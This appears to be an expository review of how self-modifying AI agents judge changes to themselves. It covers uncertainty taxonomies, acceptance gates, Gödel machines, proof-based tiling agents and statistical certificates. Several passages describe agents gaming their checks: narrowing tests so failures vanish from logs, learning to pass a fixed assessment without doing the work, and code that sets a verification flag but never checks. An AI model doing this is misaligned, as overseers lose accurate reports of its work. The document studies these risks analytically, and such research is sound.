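# What a self-modifying system can know about the effects of its own changes

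## What is uncertain when a system changes itself

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to something that governs its own later behaviour. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO revised its own rules of thumb. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, was a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Most of today's examples are agents, which are language models that call tools, run code and work through long tasks with little supervision. Many agents write notes, rules or new tools for their own later use, and some rewrite the program that runs them. Someone or something has to judge each change before its effects are known, often using the same faculties that the change will alter.

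### The loop of proposing, testing and adopting

Most of these systems run some version of the same loop. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes it for agents whose language model stays fixed while the harness changes. The harness is the prompts, memory, tools and code around the model. The version in use, called the incumbent, works through a batch of tasks and records what it did and how well it scored. The system uses those records to work out what went wrong and propose a changed version, called the candidate, which it then tests. A procedure called the gate admits or rejects the candidate. An admitted candidate replaces the incumbent and becomes the successor, later runs load it, and the loop repeats. If the gate admits nothing, the incumbent stays in use.

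Suppose a coding agent repairs bugs in a company's software and keeps an instruction file that it loads at the start of every run. It fails a task because the company's full set of automatic tests runs past the time limit, even though the repair looked right. The agent then adds a line to its instructions to run only the tests that cover the code file it has edited. Wei and colleagues warn of edits like this one, which turn a temporary workaround into a standing rule. The edit counts as self-modification because it persists and steers later runs. An agent that only appends to a log under fixed rules has not changed itself in their sense, though one that changes its policy on what to remember may have.

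An agent might edit more than its instruction file. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the changeable state of an agent into four parts: the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training; its prompts, memories and stored examples; its tools and skills; and the code and settings that tie these together, including the operators that generate changes and the objectives that steer them. Some agents store everything they learn in the harness. Others, as *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes, keep training their weights while in use, for instance by reinforcement learning or through an update procedure that was itself learned. A change to that procedure, the learning rule, affects every later change.

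The gate is also software or a prompt, so in principle the system could modify it too. Wei and colleagues define part of the gate as fixed. In their framework, a candidate may rewrite the agent's internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final assessment that scores its work.

### Four kinds of uncertainty about one rule

The agent can have four different reasons to be unsure whether the new line in the instruction file is good. Evidence that removes one of these reasons may not remove the others.

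The most familiar source of uncertainty is chance variation between runs. A language model samples its output, so the same agent with the same file may finish a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose an agent finishes a certain kind of task seven times in ten. After a failure, it adds a rule, tries again and succeeds. That success had a probability of 0.7 even if the rule does nothing. Repeated runs can separate the rule's effect from chance. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measure this variation in a benchmark of market-trading tasks by freezing an agent's stored rules, holding the market conditions fixed and running the model again.

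Repetition does not reduce model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether one's description of the world or of oneself is right. The coding agent has concluded that a test suite is slow, but the server may have been overloaded that day, or the agent may have started the suite twice by mistake. If the agent's model does not include the possibility of a second launch, timing the suite a thousand more times will make its estimate of the slowness more precise without leading it to consider that cause.

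Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematics for updating beliefs on evidence, usually assumes that one of the hypotheses being considered is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, explains that this assumption fails for such an agent because it is smaller than its world and cannot hold an exact model of it. The agent cannot hold an exact model of itself either, since a complete self-model would have to be as big as the agent. Without the assumption, probabilities may be badly calibrated and beliefs may swing back and forth forever as evidence comes in.

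A single failure is weak evidence for a diagnosis, and the trading benchmark gives some idea of how much harm relying on one can do. One of the methods that Lin and colleagues compare extracts rules from individual episodes, much as the coding agent did. On new episodes of the same family, it scored 0.46 below an agent that stored nothing, whereas the best method gained 1.60. Switching the stored rules off at test time raised its score. A method that activated a rule only after several episodes agreed scored about the same as the agent with no memory. The single-episode method also had the best average score after the experimenters reversed the relation it had learned, which would make sense if rules that are learned quickly are also replaced quickly. But none of the effects in that part of the experiment remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the result is only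 weak evidence in favor of learning rules from single episodes.

Logical uncertainty means not knowing what follows from facts one already has, such as what a known program will do. Suppose the instruction file already contains an older line, "never report a task as finished until the whole suite passes," which conflicts with the new one. The weights, the text of the file, the task and the random seed completely determine which line the model will follow on the next task. An agent with access to all of them would still not know which, because the only practical way to find out is to run the model. *Embedded Agency* notes that an ideal Bayesian reasoner has no logical uncertainty, since it knows every consequence of its beliefs, but that no real reasoner is like this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about self-improving systems, adding that they cannot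 deduce the downstream effects of a change to their own program and that their internal picture of themselves is too coarse to predict what they will do.

Another source of uncertainty is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a version was tested and those in which it is used. The agent may have tried its rule of testing only the edited file on a small program whose files hardly depend on one another, where the rule works nearly as well as testing everything. Next month it will work on a shared library, where an edit to one file breaks twenty others. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the case where users' tasks change over time from the case where the test tasks never matched them. Knowing exactly how the rule performs on the small program would not resolve either problem.

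### What the older taxonomies cover

Engineers researching self-adaptive software had been classifying uncertainties of this kind for years before language-model agents existed. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, 2025) describes the field's basic model. A managed system, such as a network of battery-powered sensors that collects readings, does the work. A managing system watches it and adjusts its settings, for example to save energy. It does this through a feedback loop with four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that share a store of knowledge.

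Researchers define uncertainty in more than one way. *Uncertainties in the Modeling of Self-adaptive Systems* (Perez-Palacin and Mirandola, 2014) borrows a very broad definition of it as any departure from complete, deterministic knowledge of the relevant system. Danny Weyns, whose definition Hezavehi adopts, narrows this to departures that may lower confidence in decisions about adaptation. *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng, 2012) defines uncertainty as a state of incomplete or inconsistent knowledge in which the system cannot tell which of two or more alternatives is true. This last definition fits a system choosing among known possibilities better than one whose true situation is not among the possibilities it considers.

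Perez-Palacin and Mirandola sort uncertainties along three dimensions:

- **Location** is the place in the system's model where the uncertainty sits. It may lie in the model's boundary (what the model leaves out altogether), in its structure, or in the values fed into it. For the coding agent, these might be other teams' programs that call the edited file, a wrong map of which files depend on which, and a bad estimate of how long the tests take.
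- **Nature** separates inherent variability, which they call aleatory, from gaps in knowledge, which they call epistemic.
- **Level** runs from knowledge (order zero) through knowing that one does not know (order one) and not knowing that one does not know (order two), to having no process that could reveal the gap (order three). Order four is uncertainty about the orders themselves.

A worked example, a video-streaming application that chooses among internet services, shows why the nature of an uncertainty matters. A naive model records only whether each service is up or down at this moment. A better one uses each service's past record to estimate the probability that it will work (one server had answered 99.29 per cent of the time over 209 days), and combining these probabilities gives a 98.2 per cent chance that the whole application works. The probabilities account for chance, but not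 for the possibility that the record is out of date because the provider has since fixed its bugs or moved its engineers elsewhere.

Other taxonomies classify uncertainty by its source. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) reviews 51 studies and groups sources into six classes: models, adaptation functions, goals, environment, resources and the managed system. Ramirez and colleagues group sources by the phase in which they arise, from requirements through design to operation, and include adaptations that change the environment unexpectedly. *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (2026) adds sources specific to language-model agents, such as stale memory, and emphasizes that sources interact. In the coding example, a stale rule harms only the runs in which the model follows it, so ordinary variation between runs can hide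 the fact that the rule is stale.

Much of this also applies to self-modifying systems. Chance variation is aleatory, and the location dimension was designed to describe model uncertainty. Logical uncertainty fits less well, because epistemic uncertainty is usually attributed to missing data, faulty data, or faulty inference from data, and the agent with two conflicting rules may have all the relevant data.

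The larger omission concerns the part of the system that does the adapting. Perez-Palacin and Mirandola deliberately set aside uncertainty in the algorithm that evaluates the model, such as doubt about whether it was implemented correctly. That is a reasonable simplification when engineers wrote the evaluator and nobody changes it afterwards, but not when the system can edit it. The 2017 review of 51 studies includes a class called "adaptation functions", which recognizes that the adapting part may be a source of uncertainty, but listing it as a source does not explain how it should judge its own replacement.

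Krupitzer and colleagues, cited in *Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing* (2018), saw that the difference was important. They hold that a system improves itself only if its adaptation logic changes, and that adjusting the managed part is not enough. One engineering answer is to stack the managers. In *The Role of Models and Megamodels at Runtime* (2018), each manager has its own sensors and controls so that a higher manager can adapt it. This is useful, but the same question then applies to the top manager, which has no manager above it. The coding agent has no such layers. The same model repairs the bugs and writes the rules, and the same file governs both activities.

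### Why a change to oneself is hard to test

A software team can try a new version on a spare machine, compare its results with the old version's, and decide whether to adopt it. This method is less reliable when a system is testing itself.

Testing a change means putting it into effect, either on a copy of the system or in live work. Lin and colleagues use a frozen, read-only copy so that nothing in the test can leak back into the agent, but the copy runs in an artificial setting where no rule it follows has lasting consequences. In live work, the change has consequences as soon as the trial begins. Wei and colleagues point out that reverting a robot's software changes its future commands but does not undo an injury.

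Even a live trial may mislead, because trying something once is different from adopting it as a policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft, tried as an experiment, might go unpredicted and unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled disposition to steal. The coding agent's rule could likewise look safer in a trial than it would be as a policy. During a trial week, a colleague still runs the full test suite every night and catches whatever the agent missed, but the colleague may stop once the shorter check is normal practice.

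Adopting an update also changes the conditions for later ones. In the process that Cai and colleagues analyse, the successor handles users' later tasks and generates the next proposals, and the reference data must be refreshed before the next comparison because they describe the system it replaced. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a first update succeeds by every measure but leaves an agent with no chance of producing another acceptable update, which a test of the first update's immediate gain would not reveal.

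The change also affects the data the system collects later. Once the coding agent runs only the tests for the edited file, its logs no longer contain failures elsewhere, which are the evidence that would count against the rule. Perez-Palacin and Mirandola recommend monitoring, in which the model's predictions are compared with what happened, to turn an unnoticed uncertainty into a known one. Here the change has removed the part of the monitoring that would detect those failures, so the records will look better after the rule is adopted, whether or not the repairs are any good.

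Finally, the reviewer may share the fault it is judging. An agent that reviews its own proposed rule uses the same weights that produced the wrong diagnosis, and quite possibly the same instruction file. If it did not think of the double launch when writing the rule, it is unlikely to think of it when approving the rule. Selecting proposals that look good to the reviewer makes this worse. *Embedded Agency* considers proposals heavily optimised to look good to one set of prior beliefs, and doubts that those beliefs can still be trusted to spot what is wrong with them. An outside reviewer helps to the extent that it misses different things, so a second copy of the same model is a poor choice. Wei and colleagues require the final assessment to be beyond the agent's reach. This prevents the agent from editing the assessment but, by their own account, does not prevent it from learning to pass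 without doing the job.

### The two errors a gate can make

Everything so far concerns the gap between a version's true score and its measured score. The true score is how well the version does what its users want, over all the situations it will meet. The measured score is how well it does on the tests actually run. The gate has to rely on the measured score.

A system deciding whether to replace its current version with a modified one can make two kinds of error. It can adopt a modified version whose true score is no better than the current version's (false adoption), or reject one whose true score is better (missed improvement).

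A system can falsely adopt a candidate that is only slightly worse than the incumbent. Cai and colleagues split the change in true score into a part from tasks that the incumbent fails and a part from tasks that it already does well, each weighted by how common those tasks are. Suppose the coding agent fails 10 per cent of the time. The new rule raises the average score on the failed tasks by 0.3, which adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the overall score. It lowers the average on the other 90 per cent by 0.04, which subtracts 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. The successor is therefore worse by 0.006 overall, but a gate that retests only the failed tasks measures only the 0.3 gain and adopts it.

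*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines the two errors formally. Let *p* be the incumbent program, *q* the candidate program, and *J* the true score, which may not be computable in general. A gate *V* takes *p* and *q*, always halts, and returns 1 to accept *q* or 0 to reject it. The gate is sound if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 implies *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) for every pair, which rules out false adoption. It is complete if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) implies *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 for every pair, which rules out missed improvement.

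It is easy to make a gate sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. A gate that rejects everything is sound because it never adopts a bad change, but it also misses every improvement. A gate that accepts everything is complete because it misses no improvements, but it also adopts every harmful change. So a claim that a gate "never adopts a bad change" is of little use unless we also know how many good changes it refuses. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for unrestricted programs. In practice, making a gate stricter tends to reduce harmful adoptions but increase missed improvements. In the trading experiments of Lin and colleagues, stricter acceptance halved harmful adoptions from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, while missed improvements rose from none to 16.5 per cent.

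The errors also differ in how long they last. A false adoption goes into the file and every later run loads it, whereas a missed improvement leaves the current version in place, and the agent may well propose the same change again. This is a reason to worry more about false adoption, but only up to a point, because an agent that keeps rejecting good repairs also keeps failing its users.

### Five views of how to decide

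Researchers and engineers have given five broad answers to the question of what the coding agent should do with its new rule. The proof view is that the agent should adopt the rule only after deriving, from stated assumptions about itself and its work, that the successor will do better. The statistical view is that it should adopt the rule if test results on a sample of tasks are strong enough to keep the probability of false adoption below a chosen limit. The search view is that it should write and try many different rules, keep the promising ones (including some that are not yet the best), and build further changes on those. The expected-value view is that it should weigh the rule's probable gains against its probable losses and the resources it requires, and run another test only when what it might learn justifies the resources the test would use. The fifth view is that a person or a separate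 system should decide whether to approve the rule, introduce it in stages, and keep the old file for rollback, which means restoring an earlier version after a change has gone wrong.

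## The case for adopting only changes proved to be better

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents the most complete design based on the proof view, the Gödel machine. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 built mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine's program likewise contains a full description of itself.

### How a Gödel machine decides

The machine runs two programs side by side. The solver does the ordinary work and can be any existing learning algorithm. The searcher looks for improvements to any part of the software, including itself, and may carry out a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

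A proof has to start from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The designer supplies them, and they cover:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory from one time step to the next;
- what each instruction costs, and which inputs count as reward or punishment;
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, if only as a set of probability distributions that includes the true one;
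- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability;
- the complete starting software, which can include its own description without circularity because a program can contain a routine that prints the program;
- the utility function, normally the expected total reward from the present step to the end of the machine's life.

The searcher tries short programs that write proofs. These programs can read the machine's memory, but they can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as appending an axiom or applying a rule of inference. They therefore cannot insert an invalid step, though they may fail to prove anything useful. One of the instructions turns a current reading of memory into a theorem, so the machine can also reason from what it has observed. The search runs in rounds, each with twice the time budget of the one before. Each program gets a share of that time in proportion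 to a probability the designer assigned to it at the start.

To trigger a rewrite, a proof must end in a statement called the target theorem:

*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*)

Here *u* is the expected total reward from *t* onwards. If the machine does not switch, it keeps running its current software, including the search for other rewrites. The theorem specifies a time because checking and switching take time themselves. The machine confirms that *t* has not yet passed, waits for it, and then hands control to the rewrite. It only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. For instance, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine saves more time than installing the change takes, whatever the total reward turns out to be.

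### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that if a machine with sound axioms adopts the first rewrite it can justify, that rewrite is worth more than waiting for another. In this sense, which he calls global optimality, the machine does not settle for a small gain and miss a larger one. The right-hand side of the inequality in the target theorem already includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those were worth more, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

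The left-hand side covers the successor's whole future, including every change it later makes. A rewrite that would lead to ruinous later rewrites should therefore fail the test now. So should a rewrite that replaces the utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, since the machine evaluates the replacement using its present utility function.

The result is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the initial searcher and the available time and memory, so it does not guarantee that the machine finds the best program that exists. If the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find a far better program, that program adds nothing to the value of waiting, and a mediocre rewrite counts as optimal. If the searcher never finds a proof, the machine keeps its original software, however poor. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove,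 and replies that humans could not do much about those either. But engineers routinely adopt useful changes without proof, and Moser and colleagues show that an automatic gate that never accepts a bad change must refuse some good ones.

### Where uncertainty sits in the design

Schmidhuber answers the objection that the real world is uncertain by writing the uncertainty into the axioms. The machine can then prove, for example, that a certain input will arrive within about 15,600 steps with probability above 0.998 under every distribution the axioms allow. It can also prove that an experiment is worth the resources it uses. For computers that make random errors, he suggests a version in which theorems themselves hold only with some probability.

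Requiring proof that a change is better deals well with chance variation, and with distribution shift if the axioms allow for it. It deals less well with logical uncertainty. If a claim about the machine's own code has held in a million trials, those trials don't count toward a proof unless the axioms permit an inference from them to the claim.

A Gödel machine does not measure the risk that its axioms are wrong. Suppose the coding agent from the previous section were such a machine, considering whether to run only the tests for the file it has edited. Its axioms include the statement that an edit to one file never breaks another, but in fact one edit in five does. The agent completes 10 repairs a day when it runs every test and 20 when it runs only the edited file's tests. It earns one point for each sound repair it delivers and loses five for each one that breaks the program. The tests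 catch every fault in the files they cover, and the agent discards any repair that fails.

| Testing rule | Repairs completed per day | Points per day under the axioms | Points per day in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every test | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Test only the edited file | 20 | 20 | −4 |

The rewrite changes only the testing rule and leaves the searcher running, so the agent can use whatever the searcher finds later whether it switches now or waits. Under its axioms, waiting therefore only gives up 10 points a day, and the target theorem follows. The proof is valid, but the rewrite takes the agent from gaining 8 points a day to losing 4. The new rule is better only if fewer than one edit in eleven breaks another file. The axioms set that share at zero, so the agent has no reason to check how close the real share is to one in eleven.

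A more careful designer might give a 5 per cent probability to one edit in five breaking another file, and 95 per cent to no edit doing so. The expected daily scores are then 18.8 for the new rule and 9.9 for the old one, so the machine can still prove that it should switch. If one edit in five does break another file, the machine will lose points at first, but it can learn from the breakages and prove that it should switch back.

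The machine with the flat axiom has no such way out. It receives reports of broken files as inputs and records them as theorems, although its axioms imply that such reports cannot occur. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber's optimality result assumes that the axioms are consistent. He points out that probabilistic axioms avoid such contradictions, because an event with probability below 1 can fail to happen without contradicting them. But with probabilistic axioms, a run of bad forecasts does not signal a problem either, unless the axioms already contain a better alternative.

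The designer could allow for a much wider range of environments, perhaps every one that a computer could simulate. That would leave less to be wrong about, but the designer would also have to assume a weight for each environment, and useful theorems would be harder to prove. The machine also can't simply correct its axioms later, because Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, allows it to change them only if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful. It may therefore have to rely on a false axiom in the proof that removes it.

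### The argument from accumulated risk

Proof has an advantage in a long series of changes, where independent risks from each change would add up. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introducing his 2013 paper with Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, said that the total probability of catastrophe should have no significant part that arises independently at each self-modification.

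A risk that looks negligible for a single change can become close to a certainty over many changes. Suppose each change carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk of disaster. The risk of at least one disaster is below 10 per cent after 100 changes, about 63 per cent after 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and above 99 per cent after 5,000.

Suppose instead that a system proves each change safe from one fixed set of axioms, and that the axioms have a 5 per cent chance of being false. That is fifty times the risk per change in the first case. But if the axioms are true, none of the proofs fails, so the total risk stays at or below 5 per cent however many changes the system makes. With an independent risk of 0.1 per cent per change, the total passes 5 per cent at the 52nd change. Yudkowsky claims that proofs are as strong as their axioms, and that they add no significant new risk at each step if the axioms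 are true. He does not claim that they give absolute safety.

In Muehlhauser's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Benja Fallenstein, a researcher who took part in MIRI's workshops, considers a system that rewrites itself a billion or so times. A failure risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough to give it a 99 per cent chance of success overall. Showing by trial that the risk is that low, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. Fallenstein adds that the trials could not be run anyway, because they would have to show how an early rewrite will turn out once the system is far more capable and works in situations that nobody can yet simulate.

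The argument's 63 per cent figure depends on the risk per change staying constant. If the risks were 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent and so on, the total would never exceed about 1.1 per cent. The statistical view deals with accumulated risk by enforcing a limit of this sort. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, made the related objection that failures in some random processes are so strongly correlated that the total risk stays bounded even though every step involves chance. When Muehlhauser put this to Fallenstein, Fallenstein agreed that it would allow slightly larger risks on some steps, but held that most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

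The figure also measures the chance of at least one failure, which matters most when a single failure is irreparable. If the coding agent adopts a bad testing rule and someone restores the old file a week later, the agent can continue making changes. Yudkowsky is concerned with a narrower class of changes that could cause a catastrophe, for example by altering how the system represents or interprets its goals. He considers average scores on test problems unsuitable for these changes.

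The advantage of proof also shrinks if each change puts new axioms at risk. Axioms about a computer chip stay true from one rewrite to the next, and Yudkowsky expects early self-modification to take place in that nearly deterministic setting. But axioms about users and their tasks may fail when a successor takes on work that the designer did not foresee. If every successor does so, each change again carries an independent risk. A long series of proofs also requires each version to trust the reasoning of the next, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

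### What proofs about self-changing agents cover

Researchers have proved some properties of agents that modify themselves. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Amazon for running agents that write their own tools. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, so a change to the system's code that breaks a proved property does not compile. They prove, for instance, that a tool the agent has written directly uses only approved operations, that an agent cannot give a helper more authority than it has itself, and that the system can undo any edit it has recorded.

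Eisenach and colleagues also list what each theorem leaves unproved. The theorem that an agent stays inside its own folders covers only the text of a file's address, so the system must check for links that redirect elsewhere while it runs. The undo theorem assumes that the storage software returns the data it was given. Such a list shows where a failure might come from, but not how likely it is.

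None of these theorems is about whether a change is an improvement. In L3M, an agent's standing instructions are text files, and the agent may freely edit its own copy. The coding agent could, without proving anything, add its line about testing only the edited file and then break the shared library while staying within its permissions.

Proofs can also establish what a changed agent could never do. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, studies the repair of small programs, each a tree of AND, OR and XOR operations on a row of bits. The agent starts with AND everywhere and, under its original permissions, may change only the bottom layer of operations. Lu proves that no search method can then produce a program that outputs 1 exactly when the left half or the right half of the row is all ones. If the left half is all ones and the right half all zeros, for example,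 the program should output 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn zeros into zero, so the right half yields 0, and the AND at the top, which the agent may not change, outputs 0.

In Lu's experiments with eight bits, widening the agent's permissions raised the number of programs it could reach from 81 to 2,187. Under those wider permissions, a search that learned from counterexamples cut the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10 without making any more programs reachable. So a proof can distinguish an agent that only searches faster from one that can do something new, while a benchmark score may not. But the experiments used no neural network, and the checker tested every possible input, which means 256 inputs for eight bits and more than 10^19 for 64. Lu also notes that a proof about what an agent can reach does not show that a higher test score will carry over to deployment.

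An agent that writes proofs can modify itself without proving that the changes are beneficial. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write Lean proofs and modify themselves. Lean can check the proofs, but the experimenters compare versions of the agent by the share of tasks they solve. The plan for the version with the best score on held-out tasks included verifying intermediate steps separately, but its code only set a flag for this and never did the checking.

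### Why working systems test their changes instead

No practical learning system has chosen its changes the way a Gödel machine does, partly because the search for proofs takes so long. Schmidhuber shows that his searcher is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, one divided by the probability assigned to that program at the start. For a program of 50 instructions in a language that has 16 to choose from, the factor is 16^50, or about 10^60. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher must first prove that the replacement is worthwhile. Designers may be able to shorten the search a great deal by supplying useful theorems as axioms or by using a better automatic prover.

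Even with better provers, someone would still have to supply the axioms. To prove that the coding agent's new rule is an improvement, someone has to state formally what a good repair is, how often an edit to one file breaks another, and what work users will bring next month. The breakage rate has to be measured, and if a proof takes the measured rate as an axiom, the case for the rewrite is only as good as the measurement. Proving that a change to a language model's weights is an improvement is harder still, because that depends on what people will ask of the model, and nobody has reliable axioms for that.

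Bas Steunebrink worked on a Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's group. In Muehlhauser's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), he reported that he had solved the problem of letting a running program inspect and modify itself, which it could do about 50 million times a second. He was still encoding the rules by which the system executes its code, which would be needed for proofs about that code. Automated reasoning usually assumes that the thing it reasons about doesn't change, but here that thing included the running prover. By 2016, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, he objected that proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world, that Löb's theorem undermines trust in successors, and that finding worthwhile changes with provable benefits takes either tremendous foresight or an intractable search. He turned to small, reversible changes that a system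 phases in as experience supports them.

Later systems named after the Gödel machine dropped its requirement that a change be proved better before it is adopted. *Darwin Godel Machine* calls proof of a net improvement an "impractical assumption" and relies on measured performance instead. Schmidhuber himself co-authored *Huxley-Gödel Machine* with Wang, Piękos and colleagues, which approximates the original design with coding agents that edit their own code. According to *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), self-improving systems generally run the changed code and use the results when proofs are unavailable.

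The defenders of proof did not expect a realistic system to prove everything. Yudkowsky said the work on tiling agents was very far from how a realistic AI would operate, and compared it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power before building a real chess computer. Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that a real system would prove how its code behaves on an ideal computer and use probabilities for physical hardware and the outside world. It might rely on experience for a component such as image processing, where it can recover from a mistake, but probably not for the code that checks later rewrites. The coding agent could likewise try out its new testing rule and reserve proof for the narrower claim that no edit to its instruction file can alter the gate.

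## The case for adopting changes on statistical evidence

The coding agent can try the old and new instruction files on a sample of real bugs and compare the results, so it does not need an axiom about how often an edit to one file breaks another. Since the new file may do better in the sample by luck, the agent also needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to adopt it.

### Testing a policy before using it

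An early rule of this kind comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that decides whether to replace a policy, the program's way of choosing actions. The user sets a minimum performance and an error level, such as 5 per cent. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most the error level. Setting the minimum at the present policy's performance limits the risk of adopting a worse one.

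The algorithm estimates how well a new policy would do without running it. It uses records of what earlier policies did and what reward followed, and gives more weight to records whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to choose. It then computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance from the weighted rewards.

Choosing a policy and testing it on the same records would weaken the guarantee. If the algorithm tests two bad policies that each have a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can reach 10 per cent, and a real search considers far more than two. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the records to pick one candidate and the rest to test it once. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the algorithm wrongly passed a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time,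 well under the 5 per cent limit.

The algorithm can run again after each improvement, but each run adds to the risk of accepting a bad policy. The 2015 paper put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy, over any number of rounds, at no more than twice the error level. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to *k* times the error level for *k* rounds. At 5 per cent per round, the corrected limit reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds and so no longer provides any guarantee.

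When the method is used repeatedly, Thomas and colleagues also recommended reusing old test records in later tests, even though those records had already influenced which policies came next. They expected the resulting bias to be small compared with the benefit of a larger sample. Designers of later gates have faced the same choice because fresh test tasks are expensive.

### Turning comparisons into a bet

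*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; heavily revised 2026) applies this approach to systems that modify themselves and adds a limit on false adoption across the whole series of changes. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. The certificate supports a weaker claim than the target theorem does, namely that the candidate's average score on a stated kind of task is higher than the incumbent's. It does not establish whether the system would do better to wait for another candidate.

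A system can use any method to invent and screen candidates. It then freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test before drawing fresh tasks. Both versions attempt each task, and the gate records *X*, the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. If the coding agent scores 1 for a sound repair and 0 otherwise, *X* is 1 when only the new file leads to a sound repair, −1 when only the old file does, and 0 otherwise. Because both versions face the same bugs, neither can look better just by getting easier ones.

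The gate treats these differences as the results of a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth on each pair, so after *n* pairs its wealth is

*E*ₙ = (1 + λ*X*₁)(1 + λ*X*₂)…(1 + λ*X*ₙ)

With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate adopts the candidate if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the probability of false adoption that the designer allows for this test. If α is 0.025, the threshold is 40, which ten wins in a row would reach.

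To see why the threshold works, suppose the candidate is no better than the incumbent. The bets are then fair or unfavourable, so expected wealth cannot exceed 1, whatever rule the gambler uses for when to stop. If the probability of ever reaching 40 were greater than 1/40, a gambler who stopped on reaching 40 would have an expected wealth greater than 40 × 1/40 = 1. The probability of ever reaching 40 is therefore at most 1/40, or 0.025. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

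The argument holds however often the gate checks its wealth. The gate can check after every pair, adopt the candidate as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and stop without adopting it if the tasks run out. Statisticians call a certificate with this property anytime-valid. Ordinary significance tests are not anytime-valid, so a gate that ran one after every pair and stopped at the first favourable result would adopt useless candidates much more often than the stated error level.

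The size of the stake affects how often the gate adopts a good candidate, but not how often it adopts a bad one. If every pair is a win or a loss and λ is 0.2, the wealth tends to grow only when the candidate's average gain exceeds about 0.10. A candidate with a smaller positive gain is still better than the incumbent, but the gate may never adopt it. To reduce this problem, Wu and colleagues split the starting wealth among several values of λ and add up the results.

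### An error budget for the whole series

A limit on each test leaves the problem that Thomas corrected in his erratum. Wu and colleagues solve it with an error budget, a fixed total probability of false adoption that all the tests share. If the total is δ, the *k*th test gets

α_k = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

With δ = 0.05, the first test has a level of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the third 0.0042. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), successive terms cancel and the sum over all *k* is 1. The levels therefore add to δ even if the system never stops testing. Each test uses its share of δ whether or not the candidate passes, and the system must record the test before seeing any of its results.

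The proof that the total risk stays within the budget is short. Let *H*_k be the event that the *k*th candidate is no better than the incumbent, and *A*_k the event that the gate adopts it. A false adoption at attempt *k* means that both occur. Whatever happened before the attempt, the certificate ensures that if *H*_k holds, the probability of *A*_k is at most α_k. Averaging over everything that might have happened before gives P(*H*_k and *A*_k) ≤ α_k. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

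P(at least one false adoption) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = δ

The proof does not require the tests to be independent of one another, which matters because each adoption changes which candidates the system proposes next. If the meaning of the score also stays fixed and the system changes only by adopting candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ every adoption raises the true score.

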